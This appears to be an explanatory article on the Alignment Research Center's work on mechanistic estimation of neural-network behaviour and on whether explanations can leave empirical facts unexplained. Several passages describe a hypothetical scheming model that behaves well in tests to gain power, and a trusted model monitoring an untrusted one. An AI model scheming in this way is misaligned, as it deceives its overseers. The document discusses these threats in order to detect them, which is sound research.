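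A layer with two neurons shows what this keeps and loses. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The first neuron receives x₁, the second receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and each sets negative values to zero.

| | Mean of each neuron | Variance of each neuron | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before negative values become zero | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Afterwards | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.180 |

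The Gaussian with the numbers in the second row becomes the model of this layer. If the next layer adds the two neurons, the model gives the sum a mean of 0.80, which is exactly right. But it gives the sum a 1.5% chance of exceeding 3, when the true chance is 4.7%. It also gives each neuron a 25% chance of being negative, although neither can be. Underestimating the chance of the rare event is the more serious error for ARC's purpose.

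ARC's second version describes a layer's activations as a sum of features. Each feature has a direction and a distribution of strengths, and the features vary independently. If a disaster requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sparse autoencoders produce similar descriptions, but researchers normally train them on recorded activations, which are unlikely to include a disaster. ARC instead derives each layer's features from the previous layer's by minimizing a bound on the KL divergence. It can calculate this bound without samples.

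However, KL divergence is an average over typical behaviour. A "lethality" feature could determine whether an action is catastrophic and still add almost nothing to the description of ordinary activations, so the method might leave it out. ARC had not found a better measure, and its experiments had not beaten importance sampling, which deliberately draws suspicious inputs more often than they occur and then corrects for the oversampling.

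### Facts that covariances miss

The Gaussian version can give wrong estimates for memorized facts even on typical inputs. Suppose that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan play baseball, and all four names are equally common. Half of the Michaels and half of the Jordans play each sport, so neither first name nor last name covaries with the sport. Under a Gaussian model, the sport would therefore be independent of the full name, and we would estimate that a network that has memorized all four facts is right half the time.

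A statistic that involves all three quantities does contain the facts. If Michael, Jordan and basketball are each represented by +1, and Tim, Duncan and baseball by −1, the product of the three numbers is +1 for every player, so its average is 1. If the sport were independent of the name, the average would be 0.

Larger tables require more of these statistics. If a network has stored random yes-or-no answers for 1,024 ten-bit keys, statistics that combine the answer with at most two of the key's bits account for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Getting every answer right takes all 1,024 possible statistics, including those that use more of the bits, which is one per table entry. A complete set of statistics is therefore the same table in another form. The version with features can also hold the facts if each player has a separate feature whose direction includes the right sport,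 but then the features form a list of the players.

### ARC's two objections to its own method

ARC considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed. Its first objection is that the model of a layer doesn't record how the network computed that layer's values. For example, let h be a complicated function that outputs 1 for half of all inputs, with no recognizable pattern. The first layer of a network turns x into the pair x, h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do.

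The activation model can't represent the connection between x and h(x), so after the first layer it treats h(x) as a coin flip independent of x. The second layer computes h(x) again, and the model treats the result as another independent coin flip. It therefore gives the two values a 0.5 probability of matching, when the true probability is 1. ARC hopes to fix this by noticing that the two layers do the same computation and treating h(x) as a single coin flip that both share. This requires modelling all the layers together.

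The loss on memorized facts has the same form. If h is a table of random yes-or-no facts, the loss compares the network's h(x) with the right answer, which is also h(x). Someone who models these as two independent coin flips will predict 50% accuracy for a network that is always right. But the second copy of h is outside the network, so nobody can discover the match by comparing two parts of the network.

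ARC's second objection applies to a model of all the layers together. Such a model may or may not allow combinations of activations that no input could produce.

A model of the activation distribution that allows activations which never occur in reality will have trouble with a network that checks its own consistency. For example, the network might compute a quantity in two ways and compare the results. In reality the results always agree, but the model gives them some chance of disagreeing, so its estimate may have little to do with what the network does.

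If the model allows only combinations of activations that some input produces, it amounts to a distribution over inputs, and its estimate is exactly right for that distribution. This rules out some reasonable estimates. For example, ARC imagines a function that is equally likely to output 0 on every input or to output 1 on a single input, where finding out which is computationally infeasible. With a million possible inputs, a sensible estimate of how often it outputs 1 is one in two million. But the model can only give an estimate above zero if it includes an input on which the function outputs 1, and nobody can tell whether there is one, so in general the estimate has to be zero.

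ARC concluded that an estimate should not depend on any particular distribution over activations. One could instead keep track of averages, covariances and similar quantities. There need not be a distribution with exactly those values, as long as nobody knows of a specific contradiction between them.

### Models fitted to recorded activations

The models described so far are analytic, meaning they are computed from the weights and a stated input distribution. To build an empirical model instead, one runs the network on sample inputs, records the activations and fits a distribution to them. An empirical model easily gets the h(x) example right, because the recorded output is always 1. But it would give the same answer whatever the first layer did, so it doesn't explain why the output is always 1.

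An empirical model captures the correlations that memorized facts produce, but it may not distinguish them from correlations in the text. Suppose the directions for Michael Jordan and for basketball are active together after layer 6 of Pythia. The early MLP layers may have looked up Jordan's sport, or the sample texts may mention basketball just before Jordan's name and attention may have copied it. The fitted covariance could be the same in both cases. In an analytic model, a correlation due to the stored fact has to be derived from the weights, while a correlation in the text has to be part of the stated input distribution. The analytic model therefore separates what the network has stored from what the text supplies, but only if someone can carry out the calculation.

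Empirical models can still help estimate rare events. One, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded vector near the output into two parts and recombines parts from different samples, so n samples yield n² combinations. In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported tests of such methods on transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the network's internals performed better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which uses only inputs and outputs.

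### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing also recombines recorded activations, but it does so to test an explanation someone has already proposed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced it in 2022, partly inspired by ARC's ideas. Researchers have to specify which parts of the network matter and what each of them represents. For a part that supposedly doesn't matter, they replace its activations with those from a randomly chosen input. For a part that supposedly represents some property, they use activations from another input with the same property. If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change.

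They report the result as the percentage of loss explained:

(randomized loss − scrubbed loss) / (randomized loss − original loss),

where the randomized loss is what remains after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. If the original loss is 0.2 bits, the randomized loss is 3.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.5, the explanation accounts for 2.7/3.0, or 90%.

Suppose the explanation is that, after layer 6, an athlete's vector matters only through the athlete's sport. To test this, researchers would replace Jordan's vector with another basketball player's. A score of 90% would be good evidence that the later layers use little besides the sport. It would not explain how the network determines the sport, because the early layers look it up for the replacement player just as they did for Jordan. The researchers also need a list of athletes and their sports to choose the replacements. The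 test therefore relies on the facts twice, and the score does not reflect the bits they take up.

The score is also an average, so the loss could rise from 0.2 to 0.5 bits either because the explanation is slightly wrong for every athlete or because it is completely wrong for a tenth of them and perfect for the rest. An explanation in which every detail of every part matters allows no substitutions and so scores 100%. A high percentage is therefore informative only if the explanation allowed a lot of substitution.

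### The matching sampling principle

Causal scrubbing takes its activations from samples, so ARC would not call it mechanistic. A mechanistic estimate never relies on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones, whether for the whole network or any part of it. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, that doesn't justify concluding that they are correlated in general.

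ARC illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. For a mechanistic estimate, we assume the scores behave like independent coin flips. We then can't infer anything about the unchecked scores from the 1,000 we checked, so we estimate that the unchecked scores average zero. This makes the overall estimate 40/2³⁰, which is practically zero, even if we picked the 1,000 numbers at random. If the coin-flip assumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be a reason that someone could point out and add to the estimate.

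ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates need never be worse than sampling. In its average-case form, the conjecture is that for every network architecture and level of precision, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, averaged over networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend the conjecture to weights that are not random, provided the method also receives the history of training or whatever other process selected them. This extension, which they call bold, implies, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

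An obvious criticism is that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC tried to get around this with a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic method always beats sampling by enough to make the cumulative squared error finite. With sampling, the squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, so the cumulative error is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. If the stronger conjecture were true, ARC could perhaps have found mechanistic methods by searching for methods with finite cumulative error, which is a purely formal property.

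In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample disproves one version of the stronger conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. Methods with a finite sum exist for some problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfies a random logical formula. But quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their samples evenly instead of drawing them independently, often have a finite sum too, and they aren't mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle. They regard the person-year they spent on the conjecture as a strategic mistake, partly because they could have predicted that AI systems would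 soon have a good chance of settling it.

### Cumulant propagation

The best evidence for the principle comes from MLPs with random weights. Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of one such network over Gaussian inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, follows ARC's conclusion that one should track statistics instead of a distribution.

The first-order cumulants of a set of quantities are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. In the example with four athletes, the average product of 1 is a third-order cumulant.

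The method keeps cumulants up to some order K. Multiplication by a weight matrix changes them according to a simple exact rule. The activation function, which sets negative values to zero, requires an approximation. If two neurons receive Gaussian values with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, their covariance afterwards is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

For c = 0.6, the first three terms are 0.150, 0.029 and 0.001, which gives the 0.180 in the table above. In a random network with n neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so a few terms are enough in a wide network. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink this way, so the method has to treat it separately. When Wu and colleagues left out this correction and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

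With the corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers, and if one wants a sufficiently precise estimate, a version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers activation functions that are polynomials, but their experiments used the usual kind. For networks with 256 neurons per layer, they compared the squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation:

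| Hidden layers | Result for the best versions |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller than with sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger than with sampling once K reaches 4 |

The method does particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a value in the last layer exceeds 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would almost certainly miss an event with a probability of about two in a million, but the method's typical error for such events was under 30% of the probability.

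### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L layers the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, so the bound would grow with depth. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to improve on the method. AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning contests, ran the challenge with ARC. Contestants submitted programs that receive the weights of a random MLP and estimate the average value of each neuron in the last layer. They could use any method, including sampling.

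In Phase 1, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the computing budget allowed about 65,000 runs of each network. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, which closed in October, the organizers chose 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. The change lowers L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, so if the conjecture is right, the bound for K = 3 becomes 512 times smaller.

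In *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, the contestant pscamillo (2026) examined why the mechanistic approach fell behind and found that the Gaussian version overestimates the final averages of the Phase 1 networks by about 0.8%. The bias is absent from the first layer's output and grows with depth. Multiplying the final estimates by 0.9921 cut the squared error to about a third, including on networks that weren't used to choose this factor. On 12 networks, adding third-order cumulants took about 500 times as much computation as this multiplication and did no better on average.

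Even so, the corrected method's score, based on squared error, was nearly four times worse than ordinary sampling's. The factor 0.9921 also came from measurement, and pscamillo could not derive it from the propagation rules. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the Alignment Research Center says it is less interested in fine-tuned constants and heavy use of sampling, though the main prizes depended only on the score. Other contestants may have found better mechanistic methods without describing them. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a participant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than the participant's own, nearly all of them undocumented.

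### Random networks contain no learned facts

The networks in these experiments are untrained, so they have not learned any facts. The experiments also estimate an average output, and there is no right answer to compare it with. The results show that one can follow a distribution through many random weights, but not whether one can still do so after training has adjusted the weights to pair 1,500 athletes with their sports.

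Modelling the distribution of activations may be difficult in trained networks. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by reducing a mechanistic estimate of its error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable as training makes the weights less random. For trained networks, they suggest dividing the weights into a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random part. In the network that memorized 1,000 random answers, the structured part would have to account for all 2,000 bits, and a few low-order cumulants won't contain them.

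One reader of ARC's work asked whether ARC had become interested in recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, because activations in random ones are also nearly Gaussian. A researcher affiliated with ARC replied that this property was a reason not to study them, because trained deep networks don't have it. ARC would eventually have to do without it, and the researcher wanted to reach that stage as soon as possible.

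ARC's plan for trained networks is to watch training, record each structure as it forms, and pass it to the estimator as advice. In ARC's 2026 research overview, one of its researchers admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this kind, and writes that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

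## "Barack" followed by "Obama": whether some facts should be left unexplained

David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, came to suspect that if ARC's plans failed, the most likely cause would be empirical regularities, the patterns in the data that an explanation takes as given. After leaving ARC, Matolcsi described the problem in a 2025 sequence of posts, which ARC recommended in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

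### A harmless brute fact and a dangerous one

ARC's plans rest on the no-coincidence principle, the belief that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation and that, in the right formal language, the explanation is not much longer than the statement. One example is the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If neighbouring numbers were prime independently of one another, about one in (ln N)² would start such a pair, and these chances add up to infinity over all N. This argument explains in a few lines why one should expect the conjecture to be true, though it does not prove it. A neural network is also a mathematical object, so ARC hopes to explain its behaviour with similar arguments.

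The principle doesn't help with "Barack", after which GPT-2 predicts "Obama". People write the two words together because a man of that name won the American presidential election of 2008. Economic and political conditions explain the victory, earlier decisions explain the conditions, and so on back to the Big Bang. But nobody can hope to find this history inside GPT-2. An explanation of the network has to stop at the empirical regularity that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text.

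Good behaviour in tests is another pattern that an explanation could take as given, but the explanation then couldn't detect one kind of scheming. A model might behave well because it wants power and has worked out that good behaviour in tests will help it get power.

Matolcsi therefore asked for a way to distinguish facts that obviously have no explanation in the network from facts complex enough to conceal deception.

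### Capacity allocation

According to Matolcsi, ARC's thinking in 2025 was to design a loss function for explanations that reflects how important each phenomenon is to explain, rather than draw a sharp line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. An automated search would build up the explanation piece by piece while the model was training, with a computing budget set as a percentage of the model's own. The search would find the easy and important pieces first, and ideally it would explain every part of the behaviour that could conceal deception before the budget ran out. Capacity allocation is the problem of spending this limited budget on the right phenomena.

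The language of explanations would have to treat simple regularities like axioms, so that the search gains nothing by trying to explain them. It would also have to make "the AI behaves nicely in tests" easy to break down into smaller claims, such as "the AI wants power" and "pretending to be nice is a good way to get it". If the AI did reason this way, the search would find the smaller claims and get a better score. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for building such a language and doubted that one was possible.

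Some facts that a model has merely memorized have deeper causes. Suppose a model has memorized that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts in its decisions, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation of its behaviour would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. A loss function that rewards this could lead the search to look for Newton's theory, which the model never learned. The search could then take arbitrarily more computation than training did, and it might use up its budget before it reached anything related to deception.

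Counting bits, as surprise accounting does, doesn't remove the temptation. Suppose each fact about a falling or orbiting body takes 20 bits to state by itself, and the law of gravity takes 200 bits but reduces each fact to 5. Two facts take 40 bits to list separately and 210 with the law, but for 100 facts the law reduces the total from 2,000 bits to 700. The law would still score better even if the model had memorized all 100 facts separately. The 200 bits measure only the length of the law, not the work of discovering it.

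Matolcsi doubted that anyone could separate how a model thinks from what it knows about the world and explain only the thinking. Some of that knowledge also matters for safety. For example, estimating how likely a model is to encounter a signal to start a coup may require explaining what it expects to see after deployment. And a model's thinking could be full of puzzles that the model can't explain either, as human psychology is.

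Matolcsi concluded that the loss function would probably have to reward explaining only what the AI itself knows. But this may treat the AI too much like a person. It makes no sense, for example, to ask what one of ARC's networks for finding the second-largest number understands.

ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophes. Suppose a weaker, trusted model can reliably recognize catastrophic actions given a very long time to think. One can attach it to a stronger, untrusted model and treat the pair as a single network that outputs "catastrophic" or "not catastrophic". The search would then only need to find an explanation for why the output is so rarely "catastrophic", and could focus on the parts of the untrusted model that affect this. However, ARC had no plan for tracing importance back through the trusted model, and Matolcsi felt that the assumption had hardly brought ARC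 closer to a solution.

### Letting training choose the axioms

One commenter on Matolcsi's post replied that training already solves a problem like this. A language model doesn't have enough weights to memorize "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and every similar fact separately, but it does have to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, determines which facts the model memorizes and which it derives from something more general, so no one has to decide this by hand.

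The commenter hoped that a loss function for explanations could treat a fact as an axiom only to the extent that training does. If a model never connected apples with the Moon, its explanation would contain two separate facts. "The model acts deceptively" would not become an axiom, because a model that deceives intentionally has reasons for doing so, and its deception follows from those reasons.

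Matolcsi was not convinced. If deep learning amounts to a preference for simple hypotheses combined with evidence, it is unsurprising that it learns a useful picture of the world. But such a preference does not necessarily rule out scheming. The search for explanations must also reliably explain scheming, even when scheming is irrelevant to the model's performance and explaining it makes nothing simpler, while putting no effort into the many other things that are irrelevant to performance. Matolcsi did not see where a preference with both properties could come from.

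Scheming may be relevant to performance. If a model passes its tests because it has calculated that it should, this calculation is one of the causes of its low loss, and someone who traces the low loss through the weights will find it. But a limited search might instead stop at "in tests, the network chooses the nice action", which predicts the results equally well. The commenter's proposal works only if the loss function for explanations follows the model's reasoning closely enough to prevent this shortcut, and the commenter did not say how to construct such a function.

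### No brute facts inside a computation

A 2026 reply to Matolcsi appears to be by Paul Christiano. Its writer had just come back to ARC, and Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he had rejoined as executive director. Both the reply and the announcement describe ARC's remaining task as separating what one learns about the world or the data from "testing computational machinery".

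According to Christiano, ARC used to imagine that an explanation would take some logical facts as given, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was alarming because if the queen's value can be accepted without explanation, it is hard to say why "the model tells the truth" can't be too.

ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs explaining. For example, suppose losing its queen makes a chess model 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent. The rules of chess and the two players' programs determine this figure, so ARC wants to derive it from them, more accurately than it could by playing out many games. If ARC fails, it can no longer excuse the failure by calling the figure an empirical regularity.

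A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what such an explanation would look like for a chess program. Christiano expected it to be about as hard to find as one for a language model, and didn't expect people to be able to read the rules of chess in it. It would also never contain a statement that the model isn't trying to win. But if the model chose to play badly in some positions, the estimated chance of winning should drop there, because the explanation must include the mechanisms by which trying leads to winning.

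The same applies to the model that behaves well in tests. Its weights and the test inputs determine what it does, so its good behaviour on those inputs is a computational fact. Under ARC's new position, an explanation can't take this fact as given.

### From one explanation per question to one per network

Christiano also thinks that explaining computations no longer requires capacity allocation. ARC previously imagined an estimator G(X | π) of a quantity X given an explanation π. Since π had to explain X, someone had to choose which quantities were worth explaining. ARC now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the computing budget. For a network with random weights, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for a single π with roughly a trillion parameters, learned during training, that helps answer typical questions about the network. A very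 specific question that takes n bits to pick out may need another n bits of explanation.

The explanation has to capture all the structure the network has learned, but it can leave the unstructured details to the estimator, as with the earlier function of 100 input bits. The estimator gets more of these details right as m increases.

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC had already described a case where computation can replace a longer explanation. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to state. A correlation between cells may be due to a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do. But a pattern can produce a large correlation only if it often arises by chance. So a search through random grids should find the pattern about as quickly as it arises, if the search uses as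 much computation as the simulation.

Some computational facts may have no short explanation. Matolcsi's most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, that for every size divisible by 4 there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it while Matolcsi was there. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that everyone had overlooked a simple reason for it.

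In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. ARC also has to assume that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and Christiano thinks this is less likely than not.

### Simple facts about the data

After this change, an explanation may take facts as given only when the data come from an unknown input distribution. "Obama" after "Barack" is such a fact, because it depends on what people write. ARC's plan for a network trained on such data is as follows:

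1. Learn facts about the data distribution. ARC would represent them in the same flexible form that machine learning uses and train them to predict various intermediate quantities.
2. Prefer facts that are as simple as possible.
3. Take these facts as given and derive the network's performance from its computation.

Christiano pictures the result as a giant list of facts like "Obama follows Barack", which corresponds very roughly to a subset of the model's parameters. The explanation should show how the model's performance follows from this list and the rest of the network. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano adds that the learned facts need to generalize well because they have to describe the world where people will use the model.

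Matolcsi asked for a line between facts that can be left unexplained and facts that can't, and ARC's answer is to prefer simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of the model. Specifying the two words takes about 31 bits if each is one of 50,000 tokens. But according to Christiano, "model M always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as M itself. For a model with a trillion weights, that is about 3.6 trillion bits, using the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured.

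Stated as a fact about the data, the second claim would be that inputs are drawn at random, but every input on which M would misbehave is discarded. This would account for M's perfect record without giving the reasons for M's behavior. The claim is so long because specifying which inputs are discarded requires describing M. Christiano argues that no statistical or machine learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis.

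Sometimes facts have no explanation simpler than the facts themselves. Christiano's example is a set of pairs of x and f(x), where f is a random function. The 1,000 random answers discussed earlier are a case of this, and under ARC's rule all 2,000 of their bits would count as facts about the data.

Christiano doesn't see this as a threat, because a network that only stores random answers isn't dangerous. A misaligned model needs machinery for planning, memory and inference. The behavior of this machinery is a computational fact, so the facts about the data can be much smaller than the model.

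### Whether simplicity draws the line

The premise "This model always behaves nicely" is long only if it has to include a full description of the model, M. Someone explaining M already has its weights and could argue that referring to them should add nothing to the premise's length. The premise would then take only a few bits, and a preference for short premises would no longer exclude it. ARC's rule excludes it because premises have to be about the data, and a description of the data doesn't include M. The distinction between data and computation therefore matters more than simplicity in deciding which premises are allowed.

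The distinction holds up well in a case that looks like a loophole. Suppose the training text contains many conversations in which an assistant tells the truth. An explanation may take this as given, because it is a simple fact about the data. But the fact concerns only what comes next in the text. The explanation would still have to derive from M's weights that M predicts truthful answers, and if M did so as part of a scheme, the derivation would have to include the scheme.

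When a model helps produce its own data, we may not be able to reject a premise just because it is as complicated as M. A model that learns by acting is trained on the consequences of its actions, and new training text may include the output of earlier versions of the model. An accurate description of such data might have to include something close to M.

A single sentence can also involve both kinds of fact. The strength of a queen in games between two given programs is a computational fact. But if a language model is given "a queen is worth nine" from a chess book and predicts "pawns", its loss depends on what the author wrote. Similarly, arithmetic determines the correct answer to a sum, but the writer may get it wrong. Explaining the low loss on such sentences would require both the computational fact and a premise about how often writers state it correctly.

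The gravity example also raises a problem for choosing which facts about the data to include, because one law is simpler than a long list of falling objects. Christiano acknowledges that there is still a question about how to allocate capacity. ARC would like to model roughly the same facts that the AI has learned, which is close to what the commenter had suggested. Christiano expects that if ARC learns everything about the environment needed to predict the AI's loss, this will include at least everything the AI could have learned.

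That argument is a reason not to learn too little, whereas Matolcsi was worried about learning too much. If the description of the data includes gravity and the AI knows only about apples and the Moon, the search has wasted some effort, but the facts about both still follow from the description. If the AI has learned about gravity but the description leaves it out, some of the AI's correct predictions will look like coincidences. The wasted effort would be serious only if it crowded out the search for deception, but under the new plan, deception is part of the computation, which a separate explanation has to cover in full.

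The difficulty Matolcsi raises about scheming then becomes part of the larger question of whether ARC can completely explain a network's computation. Christiano accepts that the changes make the overall plan look much more ambitious, but he thinks they shift the difficulty to the plan's earlier steps and make the later steps more plausible.

### What ARC has not yet tried

ARC has not tested its rule for facts about the data. Christiano writes that ARC could do so fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, but he says in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that it can't yet do that even for the simplest networks. The post includes models trained on real-world data among ARC's most ambitious goals, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving those goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plans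 would work at about 0%.

Matolcsi also objects to the postponement itself. In discussions at ARC, researchers often put off the hardest questions, saying they would return to them after solving empirical regularities. ARC had earlier considered whether its plan was a shell game, in which the main difficulty moves from one subproblem to another without ever being solved. Its main answer at the time was that a formal definition of "explanation" would make the search for explanations a well-posed problem. Christiano denies that empirical regularities are a shell game because, he says, ARC is working on the hard part first.

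Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, discussed the same issue with Matolcsi in 2025. Hilton thought the best case for ARC's work was a more limited goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. Matolcsi asked for a version of this goal that would have many uses without having to solve the problem of empirical regularities. After talking to others, Hilton conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid that problem, since any realistic model that might be misaligned will have trained on data from the world.

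The only possible exception Hilton found was estimating the probability of a catastrophe when both the inputs and the catastrophe have formal definitions. Hilton did not find this compelling, because requiring formal definitions limits the method's value, and explaining the result might still require empirical regularities. One way to define the inputs formally is to have a generative model produce them from random numbers. Matolcsi pointed out that the same problem then arises for the generative model, because it also learned from real data.

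Hilton still expected empirical regularities to be no harder than heuristic explanations, and easier to study once ARC had such explanations. But the exchange persuaded Hilton that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent. In a reply a year later, Christiano mostly returned to the idea of doing one after the other.

Matolcsi was also willing to let ARC begin with algorithmic tasks. Matolcsi would be extremely surprised if ARC found one method that could explain several networks trained on different tasks, and would then have some hope that it could extend to networks trained on real data. If ARC explained only networks that find the second-largest number, Matolcsi would want to see how the method worked before becoming much more optimistic.

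## Whether an explanation has to contain the training data

A full explanation of a language model's low loss might have to include its whole training text, because the model gets its facts from that text. Other networks perform well without being given a training set. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program given only the rules of a game and a learning algorithm. To learn chess, AlphaZero started from random weights and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It ran 800 simulations to choose each move, and training adjusted the network to predict the results of this search and the outcome of the game.

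Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, points out that in principle a short program and a random seed, the number that determines all the random choices, completely specify AlphaZero. The program needs only the rules of the game and the learning algorithm. Anyone who runs it with the same seed gets the same weights, as long as the 5,000 processors that play the games deliver them in the same order.

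### A recipe longer than the model

A similar recipe for a language model has to include the training text. This recipe is public for Pythia 2.8B, the model in the study of athletes and their sports. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released the code, the text and the exact order in which it was used for training in *Pythia* (2023). The order is needed to identify which text the model was trained on, because training stopped after 299,892,736,000 tokens and the full collection has about 334 billion.

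Naming one of 50,000 tokens takes 15.6 bits, so the text takes up to 4.7 trillion bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) describes a way to shorten it, called prequential coding, which uses the model as a compressor while it trains. The untrained model encodes the first few examples and trains on them, then the partly trained model encodes the next few, and so on. Each example takes as many bits as the model's loss on it. The encoding doesn't need to include the weights, because anyone who decodes the examples in order can repeat the training.

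The method encoded the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits in 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length of a plain list. Text is much less predictable. If the average loss over training were 4 bits per token, Pythia's training text would still take 1.2 trillion bits.

| What one writes down for Pythia 2.8B | Bits |
|---|---|
| The training text, at 15.6 bits per token | 4.7 trillion |
| The training text, at 4 bits per token | 1.2 trillion |
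| The weights, at 16 bits each | 45 billion |
| What the weights can store, at 3.6 bits each | 10 billion |

AlphaZero's recipe is far shorter than its weights, but Pythia's, which includes its training text, is more than 25 times as long as its weights. Even when compressed, the text contains over 100 times as much information as the weights can store, so an explanation that included all of it would consist mostly of information the network did not retain. The recipe is more compact as an explanation of several models at once, since the same text produced Pythia models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights.

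### Where the weights come from and why they work

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued that what researchers understand about a neural network is how to build and train it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but its millions of trained weights are much harder to make sense of. They proposed dividing a description into compact principles, such as the architecture and the learning rule, and incompressible data. One of their examples of incompressible knowledge is what people know about balloons, such as that they are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones.

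*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the worry that scientists might have to include a large collection of photographs in any description of how a network sees. It asks whether weights that work well have essential properties that would allow a shorter description.

A recipe explains how training produced the weights, but not why they perform well. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, yet its recipe doesn't include Stockfish. To get this result from the recipe, one would have to repeat the training and then play the games. According to Christiano in *Returning to ARC*, predicting the winner of a match between two programs requires understanding both.

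A training recipe may not reveal what kind of algorithm the network learned. In Varma and colleagues' experiments with modular addition, a few runs near the critical training set size ended with a mixture of memorization and the general algorithm, and nobody could have identified those runs by reading the training code.

### Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. AlphaZero's weights have low complexity because the training procedure that produces them is short. A random string has a complexity about equal to its length, even though the only important fact about it is that it is random.

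Sophistication measures only the structured part of a string. It is the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string looks like a random member. The bits needed to pick the string out of that set are its random part.

Suppose a list has 1,000 answers, each a whole number from 0 to 3. The first 500 are the remainders when the input is divided by 4, and the other 500 are random. A suitable set contains every 1,000-answer list whose first 500 answers follow this rule. The set has 4⁵⁰⁰ members, so picking out this one takes 1,000 bits. If describing the set takes 150 bits, the list has a complexity of about 1,150 bits but a sophistication of only about 150.

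One could describe a network that has memorized random facts in the same way. The set would contain all networks that store some table by the same method, and the particular table would belong to the random part. As with the matrix memories, this description could be enough to predict how reliably the network recalls its table, but not to show that the table is right.

Neither measure takes running time into account, so AlphaZero's weights have low sophistication too, however much they encode about chess. Time-limited versions allow only programs that finish within a given number of steps. If the limit is shorter than AlphaZero's training, the program that trains it no longer qualifies, and the shortest description of the weights may be much longer.

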